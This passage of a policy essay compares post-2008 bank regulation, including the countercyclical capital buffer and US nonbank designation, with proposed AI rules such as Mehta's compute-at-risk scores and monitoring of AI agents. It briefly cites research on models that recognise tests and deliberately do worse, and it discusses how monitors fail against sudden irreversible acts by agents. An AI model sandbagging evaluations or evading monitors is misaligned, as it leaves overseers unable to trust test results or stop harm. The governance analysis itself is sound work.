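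But if investigators look for cut corners only after accidents, as they did there, the record will leave out races that ended harmlessly, and nobody will be able to say how dangerous racing usually is. A legislature could partly fix this by requiring companies to hand over their testing records for every release. The record would still be small, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and governments could not compel rival states to contribute.

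Gradual disempowerment has no past cases, since no society has yet lost its influence because machines took over most of its work. The INSEAD article's remark that there is no history to build on is too strong for AI in general but nearly true here. People have, however, lost bargaining power when others needed them less. English handloom weavers lost most of their earnings in the early nineteenth century as power looms spread, and Parliament refused to give them a minimum wage. Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and some political scientists have found that such countries are less likely to become democracies, though others dispute this.

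These cases help us work out what to look for, but they are a weak basis for predictions. The weavers' children could work in factories, and factory workers later gained unions and the vote because employers and governments still needed them. Oil states still need soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society that no longer needs people in these ways. None of the historical cases meets that condition, which makes it a critical disanalogy in Bartha's terms.

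Waiting for cases of disempowerment to learn from would mean letting the harm happen, perhaps irreversibly, so this gap cannot be closed in time. A rule whose threshold depends on past cases cannot work yet. Rules that require humans to make certain decisions do not need past cases, though nobody can say from experience how strict they should be.

Researchers could also use the method Ramirez applied to Nebraska and West Virginia. Industries and countries will adopt AI at different speeds, and comparing them might show early whether workers lose pay or voters lose influence where machines do more of the work. The comparison would become less informative as the same systems spread and the differences shrink. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that losses in one area speed losses in others, small early effects would also understate later ones.

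## How the post-2008 tools were built and how well they have worked

Economists had a useful warning sign for banking crises by 2002, but none of the major financial centers had a tool that acted on it until after 2008. The skeptical argument's third premise, that governments built macroprudential tools anyway, is true but incomplete. Regulators considered the central idea in 2000, rejected it, and changed their minds only after the 2008 crisis. The tools have since made banks sturdier but have not reliably stopped credit booms, and the United States is now loosening some of them.

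### An idea that regulators turned down

The BIS, whose economists found that warning sign, also hosts the Basel Committee. Central banks set up the committee after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974. *Tower of Contrarian Thinking* (Baker 2020) traces the word "macroprudential" to a committee meeting in June 1979. The committee's chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, warned that the problems of single banks could become problems for the whole system.

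In 1980 a working group under Alexandre Lamfalussy, the BIS's economic adviser, reported on the rapid growth of international lending. The group argued that each bank's lending can look sustainable when the total is not. It also argued that banks rely too much on past performance to judge risk, and underestimate how hard it will be to raise cash when the whole market needs it. The report used the new word "macroprudential" seven times, but the central bank governors left the word out of their public statement that April. Two years later Mexico told its creditors it could not keep up its payments, and a debt crisis spread across Latin America.

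In 1986 another BIS committee warned that derivatives and securitization could help firms get around rules and hide where risk ended up. The word then mostly disappeared from public documents until Andrew Crockett, the BIS's general manager, revived the idea. Crockett also chaired the Financial Stability Forum, which governments had created after the Asian crisis of 1997–98. On 6 October 1999 he wrote to the chairman of the Basel Committee to ask whether its capital rules made booms and busts worse. The rules hardly restrain lending in a boom, when profits are high, but in a recession losses reduce capital and banks cut lending to stay above the minimum. Crockett asked whether it would be better to raise requirements in good times instead.

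The committee in effect said no in March 2000. It wanted supervisors to reinforce the signals from banks' own risk models rather than counteract them. It also feared moral hazard, meaning that banks would take more risks if they expected leniency in a downturn. That fear was reasonable, because a bank with little of its own money left has a motive to gamble. But the committee was then preparing Basel II, a revision of its capital rules that relied more on banks' own models. Danielsson and other academics connected with the London School of Economics warned in 2001 that Basel II would leave banks with the least capital at the top of a boom, when the danger was greatest.

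Crockett made the argument publicly in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett 2000), a September speech to bank supervisors that compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives every security equal weight, while a macroprudential one looks at the portfolio as a whole. The two approaches can conflict. It is sensible for one bank to tighten its lending in a recession, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and their existing loans get worse. Crockett added that measures of risk tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom, so banks should build their defenses then, much as tax revenue rises automatically with incomes. Baker writes that a leading figure at the Federal Reserve complained to senior people at the BIS about the content and tone of Crockett's speeches.

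In 2001 Borio and other BIS economists suggested varying banks' capital, their reserves against bad loans, and the limits on mortgage size over the cycle. In 2003 Borio set out the framework as a whole. He and a colleague, William White, then presented the case at Jackson Hole, the Kansas City Federal Reserve's annual conference for central bankers. The economist Mark Gertler replied that their indicators were unlikely to predict crises reliably and that bad regulation, not a cycle, caused financial instability. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Ben Bernanke, who later succeeded him, rejected using interest rates against bubbles.

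Baker's history is favorable to the BIS. It relies partly on confidential interviews with BIS staff and appeared in a book that Borio and others at the BIS edited. Even so, Baker concedes that concrete proposals for policy tools advanced little between 2002 and 2008. When the crisis came, the BIS had diagnosed the problem and identified a warning sign but had not finished a rule.

### What the crisis changed

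Even in the first months of the crisis, regulators did not embrace macroprudential policy. Money markets seized up in August 2007, but in its April 2008 report to finance ministers, the Financial Stability Forum mainly called for more transparency, more disclosure and better risk management. It did not mention macroprudential policy, though it promised to study why the financial system amplifies booms and busts.

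After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the G20 leaders held an emergency summit and set up a working group on regulation. In February 2009 the group recommended giving authorities macroprudential tools, which no major international policy document had formally done before. In April the Financial Stability Forum published 17 recommendations on booms and busts, 11 of them for the Basel Committee. The first was to develop a countercyclical capital buffer, roughly what Crockett had asked for in 1999. The G20 also turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board and gave it a stronger mandate to monitor the committee. In July, staff from the BIS and the Bank of Spain published a design for the buffer. The Basel Committee included the buffer in its new rules, Basel III, in December 2010.

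The rule took less than two years because much of the thinking had already been done. Other bodies borrowed from the BIS's work, and sometimes asked the BIS to write the text, because nobody else had done as much on the subject. Baker adds that politicians wanted to show they were doing something concrete. The general idea was still vague. *The term "macroprudential"*, a 2010 article in the BIS's own quarterly, called the word a buzzword whose meaning remained obscure.

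The 2008 crisis therefore created political will more than new knowledge. The BIS had already found its warning sign in earlier crises, and the 2008 crisis persuaded the officials who had ignored it. This weakens one step of the opposing argument, that regulators succeeded because they had a fresh failure to study. They already knew enough before the crisis to design something like the buffer.

The rest of the opposing argument is stronger. After 2008, regulators largely put old tools to a new use. The buffer adds to a ratio that banks already calculated. The Basel Committee's 1988 accord had defined capital, weighted assets by risk and required capital of 8% of the weighted total, and supervisors had spent two decades checking the results. Crockett stressed in 2000 that macroprudential and microprudential policy differ much less in their instruments than in their aims and their view of how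 the system works.

The institutions that adopted the buffer grew out of earlier failures. Herstatt led to the Basel Committee, and the Asian crisis led to the Financial Stability Forum. The Latin American defaults were one reason for the 1988 accord. Finance therefore acquired its regulatory advantages gradually, over 35 years of trouble that the system survived. The first of these failures was small. Crockett described Herstatt as a little-known bank whose collapse hardly anyone expected to matter so much.

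### Spain and Hong Kong acted earlier

Some authorities acted before 2008. From 2000 the Bank of Spain made banks set aside money for loan losses based on the long-run average rather than the current year's losses. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and loses 1% of them in an average year. In a boom year it might lose only €300 million, but it still deducts €1 billion from its profits and puts the remaining €700 million into a reserve. In a bad year with €2 billion of losses, it again deducts €1 billion from its profits and draws the other €1 billion from the reserve. The method was hard to reconcile with international accounting standards, under which a year's accounts are supposed to show that year's results.

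Hong Kong capped mortgages at 70% of a home's value from 1991. The required 30% down payment kept out the most financially stretched buyers and gave lenders some protection if prices fell.

Past crises influenced both tools, but the immediate reason for adopting each was a lending boom. A banking crisis had hit more than half of Spain's banks between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s, and the Bank of Spain used past loan losses to set its charge. Several Hong Kong banks had failed in the 1980s. Neither place could raise interest rates, the usual remedy for a boom, because Spain had just joined the euro and Hong Kong had tied its currency to the US dollar.

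These are real but limited counterexamples to the claim that regulators act only after a disaster. South Korea and Thailand had similar mortgage rules, and India, Norway and Portugal raised capital requirements on property lending. But Baker describes all these measures as piecemeal and notes that the major financial centers had none. The authorities that acted early already had legal power over banks and could measure what they wanted to limit.

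The results were mixed. Hong Kong home prices fell by more than 60% between 1997 and 2003, yet the share of mortgages seriously overdue stayed below 1.5%. The cap probably helped, although Hong Kong lenders could also pursue borrowers for the whole debt. In Spain, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) found that firms borrowing from banks with larger reserves kept more of their credit after 2008. But the reserves were far too small for the property bust, and in 2012 Spain had to borrow about €41 billion from other euro countries to rescue its banks.

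### How the buffer rate is worked out

The countercyclical capital buffer is the clearest product of the BIS's campaign. The Basel Committee published a guide that turns the credit-to-GDP gap into a buffer rate. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, write it as a formula, which comes to this:

| Credit-to-GDP gap (x, in percentage points) | Buffer rate (% of risk-weighted assets) |
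|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 |
| From 2 to 10 | 0.3125 × (x − 2) |
| Above 10 | 2.5 |

Between the two thresholds, which are eight points apart, the rate rises by 0.3125 percentage points for each point of the gap, reaching 2.5% at the upper one. A gap of 6 points is 4 points above the lower threshold, which gives a rate of 1.25%, so a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra £2.5 billion of capital. Authorities set rates in steps of a quarter of a percentage point and normally give banks 12 months to comply with an increase. A bank that falls short faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

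A bank's rate depends on where its borrowers are. A bank that does 60% of its lending in a country with a 2% rate and 40% in a country with none has a rate of 1.2%. Other countries agree to apply a country's rate, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' lending there, so that foreign lenders cannot undercut domestic ones. An authority can set a higher rate, but other countries don't have to match the part above 2.5%.

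The gap is only as good as the trend that it starts from. If yₜ is the ratio of credit to GDP in quarter t and gₜ is its trend, the standard method picks the trend that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first part penalizes the trend for straying from the data, and the second penalizes it for bending. A λ of zero would make the trend equal the data, so there would never be a gap, and an infinite λ would make the trend a straight line. The Basel Committee sets λ at 400,000, which gives a trend that bends slowly.

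This method works poorly after a long boom, which mattered a great deal after 2008. The boom pulls the trend up, so when credit later falls, the gap turns negative and can stay there for years, even after lending picks up. In Döme and Sigmund's European data for 2015 to 2023, the median gap was about −17 points. Unless the trend came down, credit in a country with that gap would have had to rise by about 19% of GDP before the guide gave a rate above zero.

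No formula exists for releasing the buffer. Under the design proposed by the BIS and Bank of Spain, regulators would watch banks' losses and credit conditions and then cut the requirement quickly, but they would have to use judgment. The Basel Committee wanted regulators to use judgment when raising the buffer too, and called its approach "guided discretion."

### How authorities have set the buffer

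*The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020), a survey for Norway's central bank, reports that 15 of 33 countries had announced a positive buffer rate by the end of 2019, and that eight of those had gone to 2% or more. The 33 included every advanced economy that had ever announced a positive rate, so the share among all advanced economies would be smaller. The United States had never used the buffer, and under its framework zero is the appropriate rate in normal conditions.

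Authorities seldom followed the guide. Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom, among others, set positive rates while their gaps were deeply negative. The Czech Republic, France, Germany and Sweden set lower rates than the formula gave. Even when the rate matched the formula, officials usually justified it on other grounds. Slovakia, for example, scores each of a set of indicators from 1 to 9 against its own history and averages the scores.

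Döme and Sigmund tested whether authorities in the European Union, Norway and Iceland followed the guide. If they did, a guide rate one percentage point higher should have come with a buffer about one point higher. The estimated effect was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The result is less damning than it looks, because the guide gave a rate of zero in at least three-quarters of the observations, so authorities had little to follow. On average, they set a buffer of 0.30%, above the guide's average of 0.16%.

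Buffer rates were about one point higher in countries that had adopted a "positive cycle-neutral" buffer, a cushion that banks hold even when credit looks normal. That is partly true by definition, since the policy consists of setting a positive rate. Rates were also about 0.4 points higher where banks did not help to pay for their own supervision. Döme and Sigmund suggest that banks may gain influence over supervisors they fund, but the result is only marginally significant, and much of it may come from Sweden, the only country where the government alone pays.

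Döme and Sigmund also estimated that if European countries had followed the guide before 2008, their banks would have needed about €287 billion of extra capital by the end of 2006. EU governments later spent an estimated €240 billion on supporting financial institutions, so the buffer would have been large enough in total.

That comparison overstates what the buffer would have done. Döme and Sigmund call €287 billion an upper limit because it assumes that banks would not have met the requirement with capital they already held. The total also includes money that could not have moved between countries. Spare capital in France would not have saved a bank in Germany, and Germany is not on the list of countries where the guide would have given a positive rate. The buffer is also a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so it would have been small for the conduits that brought down so many plans.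 Under the American rule of 2004, $100 of corporate loans in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee counted as $10 of risk-weighted assets. A full 2.5% buffer would have added 25 cents of capital for those loans, compared with $2.50 if they had been on the bank's books.

### The test in 2020

The countercyclical capital buffer had its first wide test in the pandemic. Almost every country with a positive rate cut it in the spring of 2020, usually to zero. Only Luxembourg had not cut its rate when Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer finished their survey that August. Most countries that cut to zero had little to release, and most of those with larger buffers, such as Norway and the Czech Republic, kept part of them.

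It is hard to say how much this helped, because governments were also guaranteeing business loans and paying wages, and several countries restricted bank dividends. Döme and Sigmund cite evidence that banks are more willing to keep lending when an authority formally lowers the requirement than when they have to dip below it on their own, since they fear how supervisors and investors would react. But Döme and Sigmund also report that the small size of the buffers limited what authorities could do.

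Many authorities concluded that they should not wait for a credit boom to raise the countercyclical capital buffer, because the pandemic had nothing to do with lending and no credit indicator could have warned of it. The Bank of England had already raised its target for normal times from about 1% to about 2% in December 2019. Estonia adopted a positive rate for normal times in 2022 and the Netherlands did so in 2023, bringing the number of countries with such a policy in Döme and Sigmund's data to nine.

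This helps settle the earlier question of whether the buffer works mainly as a warning to banks or as a reserve. If it were mainly a warning, keeping it up in ordinary times would be nearly pointless. Authorities have come to value the reserve itself, which can absorb losses from any source, including unforeseen ones.

### Credit booms, leaks and the temptation to wait

The buffer is one of many macroprudential tools, and others have a longer record. BIS's *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* (2018) found that these tools had strengthened the financial system and slowed credit growth but had not always prevented the familiar signs of a dangerous boom. The BIS had promoted them for decades, which makes its admission of their limits somewhat more credible.

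Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017) compared 119 countries from 2000 to 2013 and found that those with more macroprudential policies had slower credit growth, especially in household lending. The effect was weaker in rich countries and in those more open to foreign finance, where borrowers could more easily borrow abroad. Such comparisons can make an effective rule look ineffective, because regulators tend to tighten rules when credit is already growing fast.

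Some of these tools' weakness comes from evasion. When Malaysia tightened its limits on mortgages to individuals, people set up companies to buy the homes. In other countries, rules on bank lending led to more lending by nonbanks, and rules on foreign borrowing by banks led companies to sell more bonds offshore. Authorities have responded by widening the rules, which makes the rules more complicated and harder to explain.

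The tools are also weakened by their reliance on authorities' judgment. According to the BIS, the costs of acting early are visible at once, while nobody gets credit for a crisis that did not happen. A harmful boom can also be hard to tell from healthy growth. The BIS found that authorities tightened more often as the credit gap rose past 2 points and then 10, so they did respond to growing risk, but often after waiting to see whether it was harmful. An exact formula was supposed to help with this problem, but the problem returned because authorities were free to ignore the formula.

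The BIS concedes that financial stability, the goal of all these tools, is hard to define. Regulators therefore aimed for intermediate goals that were easier to define, such as stronger banks and slower credit growth. They could write useful rules without a measure of financial stability because they had good reason to think that more bank capital would improve it.

### The retreat from designation in the United States

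After 2008 the US Congress also wanted a way to supervise large financial firms that were not banks. The insurer AIG had needed a government rescue, and no single agency had been watching its risks as a whole. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank as a possible threat to the financial system and put it under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the secretary, agree.

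The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued and won in 2016, when a federal judge ruled that the council should have considered the costs and how likely the company was to get into trouble. The council had released the other three by 2018, after GE Capital had shrunk drastically. It has designated no nonbank company for this kind of supervision since.

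The rules for using the power have changed with each administration. In 2019 the council decided to deal with risky activities across the industry first and to designate single firms only as a last resort. In 2023 it dropped that order of priority. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), proposed in March, would restore it. The council would again have to show that the benefits of a designation justify the costs, and would assess how likely the firm is to fail. The proposal would also raise the threshold for a threat, from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy to events that could inflict "severe damage" on it. It also treats burdensome regulation as a possible risk to stability, because such regulation could hold back growth.

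The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site, points out that the cost and likelihood tests follow the MetLife ruling. *Back to the Future* (2026), a note from the law firm Debevoise, concludes that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. According to the U.S. Treasury, the council was still working toward a final version in July.

There is a fair case for regulating risky activities before designating individual firms. If ten insurers are making the same risky bet, a rule for all of them treats the cause, while designating one leaves the other nine free to take its business. This is close to the macroprudential concern with similar exposures, but the approach depends on some agency having authority over the activity. The test of how likely a firm is to fail is harder to defend, because a large firm usually looks safest at the top of a boom. Crockett made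 the same point about measures of risk. A council that waits for signs of trouble may have to act when markets are already nervous.

The council had stopped using its designation power before the proposal. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors general, found that the council selected no company for designation between December 2019 and July 2024. That period covered two presidencies, the stricter guidance of 2019 and the looser guidance of 2023. The committee responsible for designations never met in those years, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. Member agencies said they could do their job without it, and the inspectors suggested changing the charter. Outsiders cannot tell whether the council missed a dangerous firm in that time.

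The Federal Reserve is also changing its stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and which it uses to set the bank's capital requirement. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes to make the tests more transparent and the requirements less volatile. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the board voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year. The changes could catch mistakes in the Fed's models, but they could also make it easier for banks to arrange their portfolios to suit the test, as they did with earlier measures used to judge them.

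That June, Barr, by then a Fed governor and no longer vice chair for supervision, warned that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could give credit a "sugar high" (Campbell, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). The government's view is more relaxed. At the council's 29 September meeting, Treasury staff judged the financial system resilient and the bank regulators described their work to simplify the system's rules, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

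### What a late and partial success supports

Most of the skeptic's argument holds without the word "anyway." To overcome their ignorance in 2006, regulators needed more than effort. They needed a catastrophe to make them act and an existing capital rule, already 20 years old, to act with. But the skeptic concludes only that gaps in knowledge do not make a problem intractable, and the history of the buffer supports this. Regulators built the buffer with a warning sign that is often wrong, for a goal they could not define, and have since learned to use the buffer without relying on that sign.

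Macroprudential tools have only partly succeeded, which counts against treating finance as a solved problem for AI governance to copy. Eighteen years after Lehman's collapse, the strongest rules are those that work without a new decision, such as minimum capital requirements. Officials have made much less use of tools that require them to act against a boom or single out a powerful company. This partial success does not count against the skeptic, because nobody claimed that the tools would end financial crises, and an imperfect buffer is better than the arrangements of 2006.

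Timing is the larger problem for the skeptic. In finance, the good ideas came early, but the major centers adopted them after the losses. That pattern is tolerable if the first serious failure is survivable and visible. A breakdown in a widely used AI model could prompt reform as Herstatt's failure did, since it would have a date, victims and an obvious cause. A race between developers might produce a near miss with the same effect, though rivals would have to agree on what had gone wrong. If people lose influence gradually, there may be no single event to prompt action. Spain and Hong Kong came closest to acting without one when officials tightened rules during a boom, but those officials already had authority over the banks and could already count the loans.

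## What happens when finance's tools are redesigned for AI

The skeptical argument's fourth premise is that the gaps in AI governance are like those financial regulators faced. Several economists and AI researchers have tried to adapt bank rules to AI, which gives a practical test of that premise by showing which parts still work. Their designs work best for shared models, where spare capacity can do much of what capital does for a bank. They are weaker against races, and none could measure, absorb or reverse a loss of human influence.

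### Six bank rules in AI form

Mehta's scheme is the most detailed. It covers the systems that AI companies run internally for research, testing and production. Companies often use their most capable models internally before selling them, and few laws apply to that use.

One part of the scheme is a reporting channel. Company staff, outside testers and independent researchers would send dangerous findings to a government office, which would pass each one to a group of specialists with a response agreed in advance. The other part adapts six mechanisms from bank regulation:

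| In banking | Mehta's version for AI | What already exists, in Mehta's account |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, auditing and restrictions for riskier models | Nothing equivalent |
| Extra requirements for the most important global banks | The strictest rules for "systemically important" AI companies | EU rules for models with systemic risk come closest |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities rise quickly and relax when progress slows | Nothing |
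| Public disclosure of risks | Published figures on computing use, safety tests and incidents | Some EU duties and companies' own reports |
| Living wills (plans for closing a failing bank) | Plans for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model | Some company policies, though Anthropic replaced its pause commitments in 2026 |
| Central banks' technical staff | Government experts who can check companies' claims | Institutes in the UK, the US and the EU |

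The last row takes over only part of a central bank's job, and emergency lending has no row.

### How the scores work

Three scores would determine how strict the controls are. The main one, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how far the damage could spread if a model acted against its developer's intentions:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of computing operations used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system the industry has produced. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model.

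Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent used by about 400 of a company's staff. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach (R) would be close to zero if it worked in isolation, but production systems later use the code it writes, so Mehta sets R at 0.15. Multiplying the three gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. However, the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these higher figures, which raise the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above an illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. Incomplete disclosure therefore leads to stricter regulation, whereas before 2008 banks could hold less capital by keeping assets out of sight in conduits.

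Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has deep access to the model. The company's own team spent 1,200 hours on the research agent, which count as 360 because the team is not independent. A government institute's 80 hours count as only 32 because the company gave it limited access. Including an outside contractor's work, the total is 1,680 hours, which count as 588, well short of an illustrative minimum of 1,000.

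The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. The research agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. Because it does badly on all three scores, it loses permission to write to the company's code until an independent auditor has examined it, and the company can't give it more users or tools in the meantime.

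The red-team hours are the most useful of the three for races between companies because they measure precaution directly. If a company's weighted hours fell from one model to the next, a regulator would see that its testing had weakened, even if its raw total had risen. The weights are placeholders, as Mehta says, but a regulator could improve them with practice.

### Where ECAR is blind

Suppose a company trains a very powerful model with 10²⁷ operations and keeps it in a sealed laboratory. The model has an autonomy of 0.9, but its confinement limits its reach to 0.001, so its ECAR is 9 × 10²³. Another company trains a modest assistant with 10²⁵ operations. It only answers questions, so its autonomy is 0.1, but it has more users than any other model, which gives it a reach of 1. Its ECAR is 10²⁴. Both scores are at most a fiftieth of the threshold for the strictest tier.

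Mehta anticipated the problem with the sealed model, which a company can quickly connect to other systems. The regulator would therefore recalculate the score whenever the model's reach changed and set a small minimum value of R for any highly capable model. With a minimum of 0.05, for instance, the sealed model's score would rise fiftyfold to 4.5 × 10²⁵, just below the strictest tier.

The assistant would fall outside the scheme at first because the company sells it to the public, though Mehta considers public products a natural second phase. Suppose people begin by asking it for recipes and end up letting it choose their jobs, their doctors and how they vote. It still only gives advice and still has the most users, so C, A and R stay the same, and the score does not change. ECAR measures how far one failure could spread, which is sensible for a model that might turn against its users, but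 it doesn't measure how many decisions people have handed over. A regulator could therefore watch it closely and learn almost nothing about gradual disempowerment.

### A credit gap for AI

The Capability Surge Index, the recent rate of change in total ECAR across the most important companies, replaces the credit-to-GDP gap as the signal for tightening controls. Mehta adds two faster signals: whether any model has crossed a danger threshold that officials set in advance, and how quickly models are improving on standard tests of their ability to act independently. As with the credit gap, officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it. They could not tell from the index whether a rise came from a reckless race or from good ideas spreading through the industry. Mehta replies that the credit gap also fails to separate dangerous booms from healthy growth in lending,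 and that the index is meant to make officials explain their decisions.

That reply is fair, but the index has a flaw that the credit gap doesn't share to the same extent. The index measures autonomy and reach relative to the current leader. If every company's systems became twice as autonomous in a year, the leader would still score 1 and the others would keep the same fractions. Total ECAR would not change unless training also used more computing. A company's score could even fall while its model stayed the same. A model with 50 million users has a reach of 0.5 if the leader has 100 million, but 0.25 once the leader has 200 million.

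Mehta regards this moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry. But it has a weakness like the credit gap's after a long boom, when the boom has pulled up the trend. The two added signals would catch some of what the index missed, and regulators could also measure autonomy and reach against a fixed base year. The flaw comes from how the scale is designed, so on this point finance and AI differ only in degree.

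When a regulator releases a countercyclical buffer, banks can use it to cover losses. Mehta's controls, such as audits and limits on new users, relax when progress slows, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They make harm less likely but can't pay for it afterward. Mehta's design keeps banking's principle that requirements should rise with risk, but it lacks the loss-absorbing reserve, which authorities have come to value most in the buffer.

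### The objection that the scores would mislead

Mehta lists four places where the comparison with banking fails. No accounting identity constrains AI capability, so an auditor has no totals that must balance. No market continually reprices an AI company's risk to others, as lenders do when they charge a shaky bank more. AI moves in cycles of weeks or months, which leaves officials little time to use their judgment. And if the safeguards fail, there is no lender of last resort to limit the damage.

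These gaps support a strong objection that Mehta raises. The scores are estimates built on other estimates, the industry may move too fast for the supervision that banking rules assume, and the American agency that would receive the reports currently has little interest in enforcement. Ratios and tiers might then look rigorous without the conditions that make them work, and people would trust companies more than they should.

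Mehta replies that the scheme transfers the function of the banking tools but not their form. The scores are a first attempt, and officials would correct them through practice exercises, such as a simulated theft of a company's internal agent. Risk-weighted assets are also imperfect estimates, but regulators still find them useful.

The reply is only partly convincing. Mehta's exercises would measure how quickly officials sort reports, how soon companies act on them and how long an intruder goes unnoticed. The results could greatly improve the reporting channel, but they would not show whether a model with twice the ECAR does twice the damage, or any more damage at all. Economists could check the credit gap against 36 crises, but AI regulators would have to start with incidents and near misses, which are more plentiful for shared models than for races.

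Companies would also try to lower their scores, and banking has a tested answer to this. Banks chose favorable assumptions when they used their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank therefore can't use a figure lower than 72.5% of the one from a standard method. If a bank's models produce £50 billion and the standard method produces £100 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. Mehta would have AI companies publish both their own ECAR and one from standard tables, so outsiders could see the difference.

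AI models can game tests in a way that has no parallel in banking. Mehta cites research in which models recognized tests and deliberately did worse on them, whereas a mortgage's chance of default does not change because an examiner is looking at it. A robustness score would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it detected that it was being evaluated.

The scheme would also need legal force. Mehta's candidates for the American role, an export-control bureau and a center that tests AI, can neither require companies to report nor punish those that refuse, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. California, New York and the EU have begun to give officials some of these powers. The gap between AI and finance here is one of degree, since finance also lacked clear authority when Congress had to decide who would supervise AIG.

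### Resilience in place of capital

Mendonca and Baily accept that none of the tools introduced after 2008 carries over directly to AI, because banks hold financial assets that others can value, while AI companies depend on data, models and computing power. They want to keep the reforms' logic of identifying the firms whose failure would be catastrophic and making sure they can fail safely. The reforms require large banks to hold enough shareholders' money and long-term debt for investors rather than taxpayers to bear the losses.

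In Mendonca and Baily's first adaptation, regulators would designate the AI providers, cloud platforms and chip manufacturers that the financial system can't do without and require more disclosure about them. There are few candidates. Mendonca and Baily cite an estimate from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control about 88% of the business market for large language models. Designating them might be the hard part, since the American council that can designate nonbanks has rarely done so.

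Their second adaptation replaces capital with operational resilience. A designated provider would have to prove that it has backup systems, can switch to them, and has customers who could go elsewhere. Banks would also face limits on how much they rely on one AI provider, similar to the limits on how much they can lend to one borrower. The third adaptation is stress tests. Financial firms that use AI for critical work would have to show that they could cope with, for example, the failure of a major cloud provider or a disruption to the chip supply.

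Regulators have started adapting stress tests to AI. In October 2026 the Bank of England was considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The next month it confirmed that its 2027 test of operational resilience would include threats from advanced AI, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported. That test covers cyberattacks and the disruption they cause, so it would not show whether banks' models make the same mistakes.

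Resilience rules deal with outages better than with errors. When a model stops working, everyone notices and can switch, but a model that wrongly rejects sound loan applicants keeps running, so nobody knows to switch. The backup may also have the same bias. Spare capacity is hard to arrange too. If three providers share a market equally and one fails, the other two must each immediately serve 50% more customers.

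Cecchetti and colleagues similarly think regulators can probably keep the financial system resilient by adjusting existing tools, for example by making liquidity rules account for faster deposit runs and capital rules account for more frequent cyberattacks. But they add that the concentration of AI providers and the uniformity of models may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework. An EU law on digital resilience, for instance, covers critical technology suppliers only for their cloud services and does not address the systemic risks those suppliers create.

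Mendonca and Baily consider worker displacement the deeper challenge, but they propose no remedy for it from bank regulation. They recommend broadband access, lessons in digital skills and retraining that employers help design. They admit that people who retrain for occupations exposed to AI can take a substantial cut in earnings, but they point to Denmark and Singapore as countries where training works well. Retraining depends on there being enough jobs to retrain for, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. So although Mendonca and Baily are the most confident about copying finance's tools, they don't copy them for the problem closest to a loss of influence.

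### When monitoring cannot help

Supervisors watch banks so that they can step in before a failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, examines when the same approach would work for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending payments or changing software. That depends on whether anyone can undo the action.

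Monitors can stop harm that builds up gradually only if they detect it quickly enough. In the paper's example, a trading agent is drifting toward its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. Monitors that check ten times a second detect the problem after about 3.5 seconds on average, which leaves time to stop it. By the same formula, monitors that check every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes.

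For a sudden, irreversible act, they reach a much bleaker result. Let Λ be the yearly rate at which such acts occur and T the number of years. The chance of at least one is

P = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

If the rate is 2% a year, the chance over ten years is about 18%. Only prevention changes this, not more monitors, faster reactions or more power to intervene. For example, if the operator removes permissions that account for half the risk, the chance falls to about 9.5%.

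This result follows almost immediately from its assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the act is instantaneous, that its likelihood depends only on which actions the agent can take, and that nothing the monitors do affects it. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimated from real systems. They defend the main assumption by pointing out that a monitor learns of an instantaneous act only when it happens.

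That defense is weaker when warning signs come before the loss. A hacked agent may behave oddly for an hour before sending a ruinous payment. A monitor that shuts it down after a minute removes the other 59 minutes of danger, a benefit that the model's assumptions exclude.

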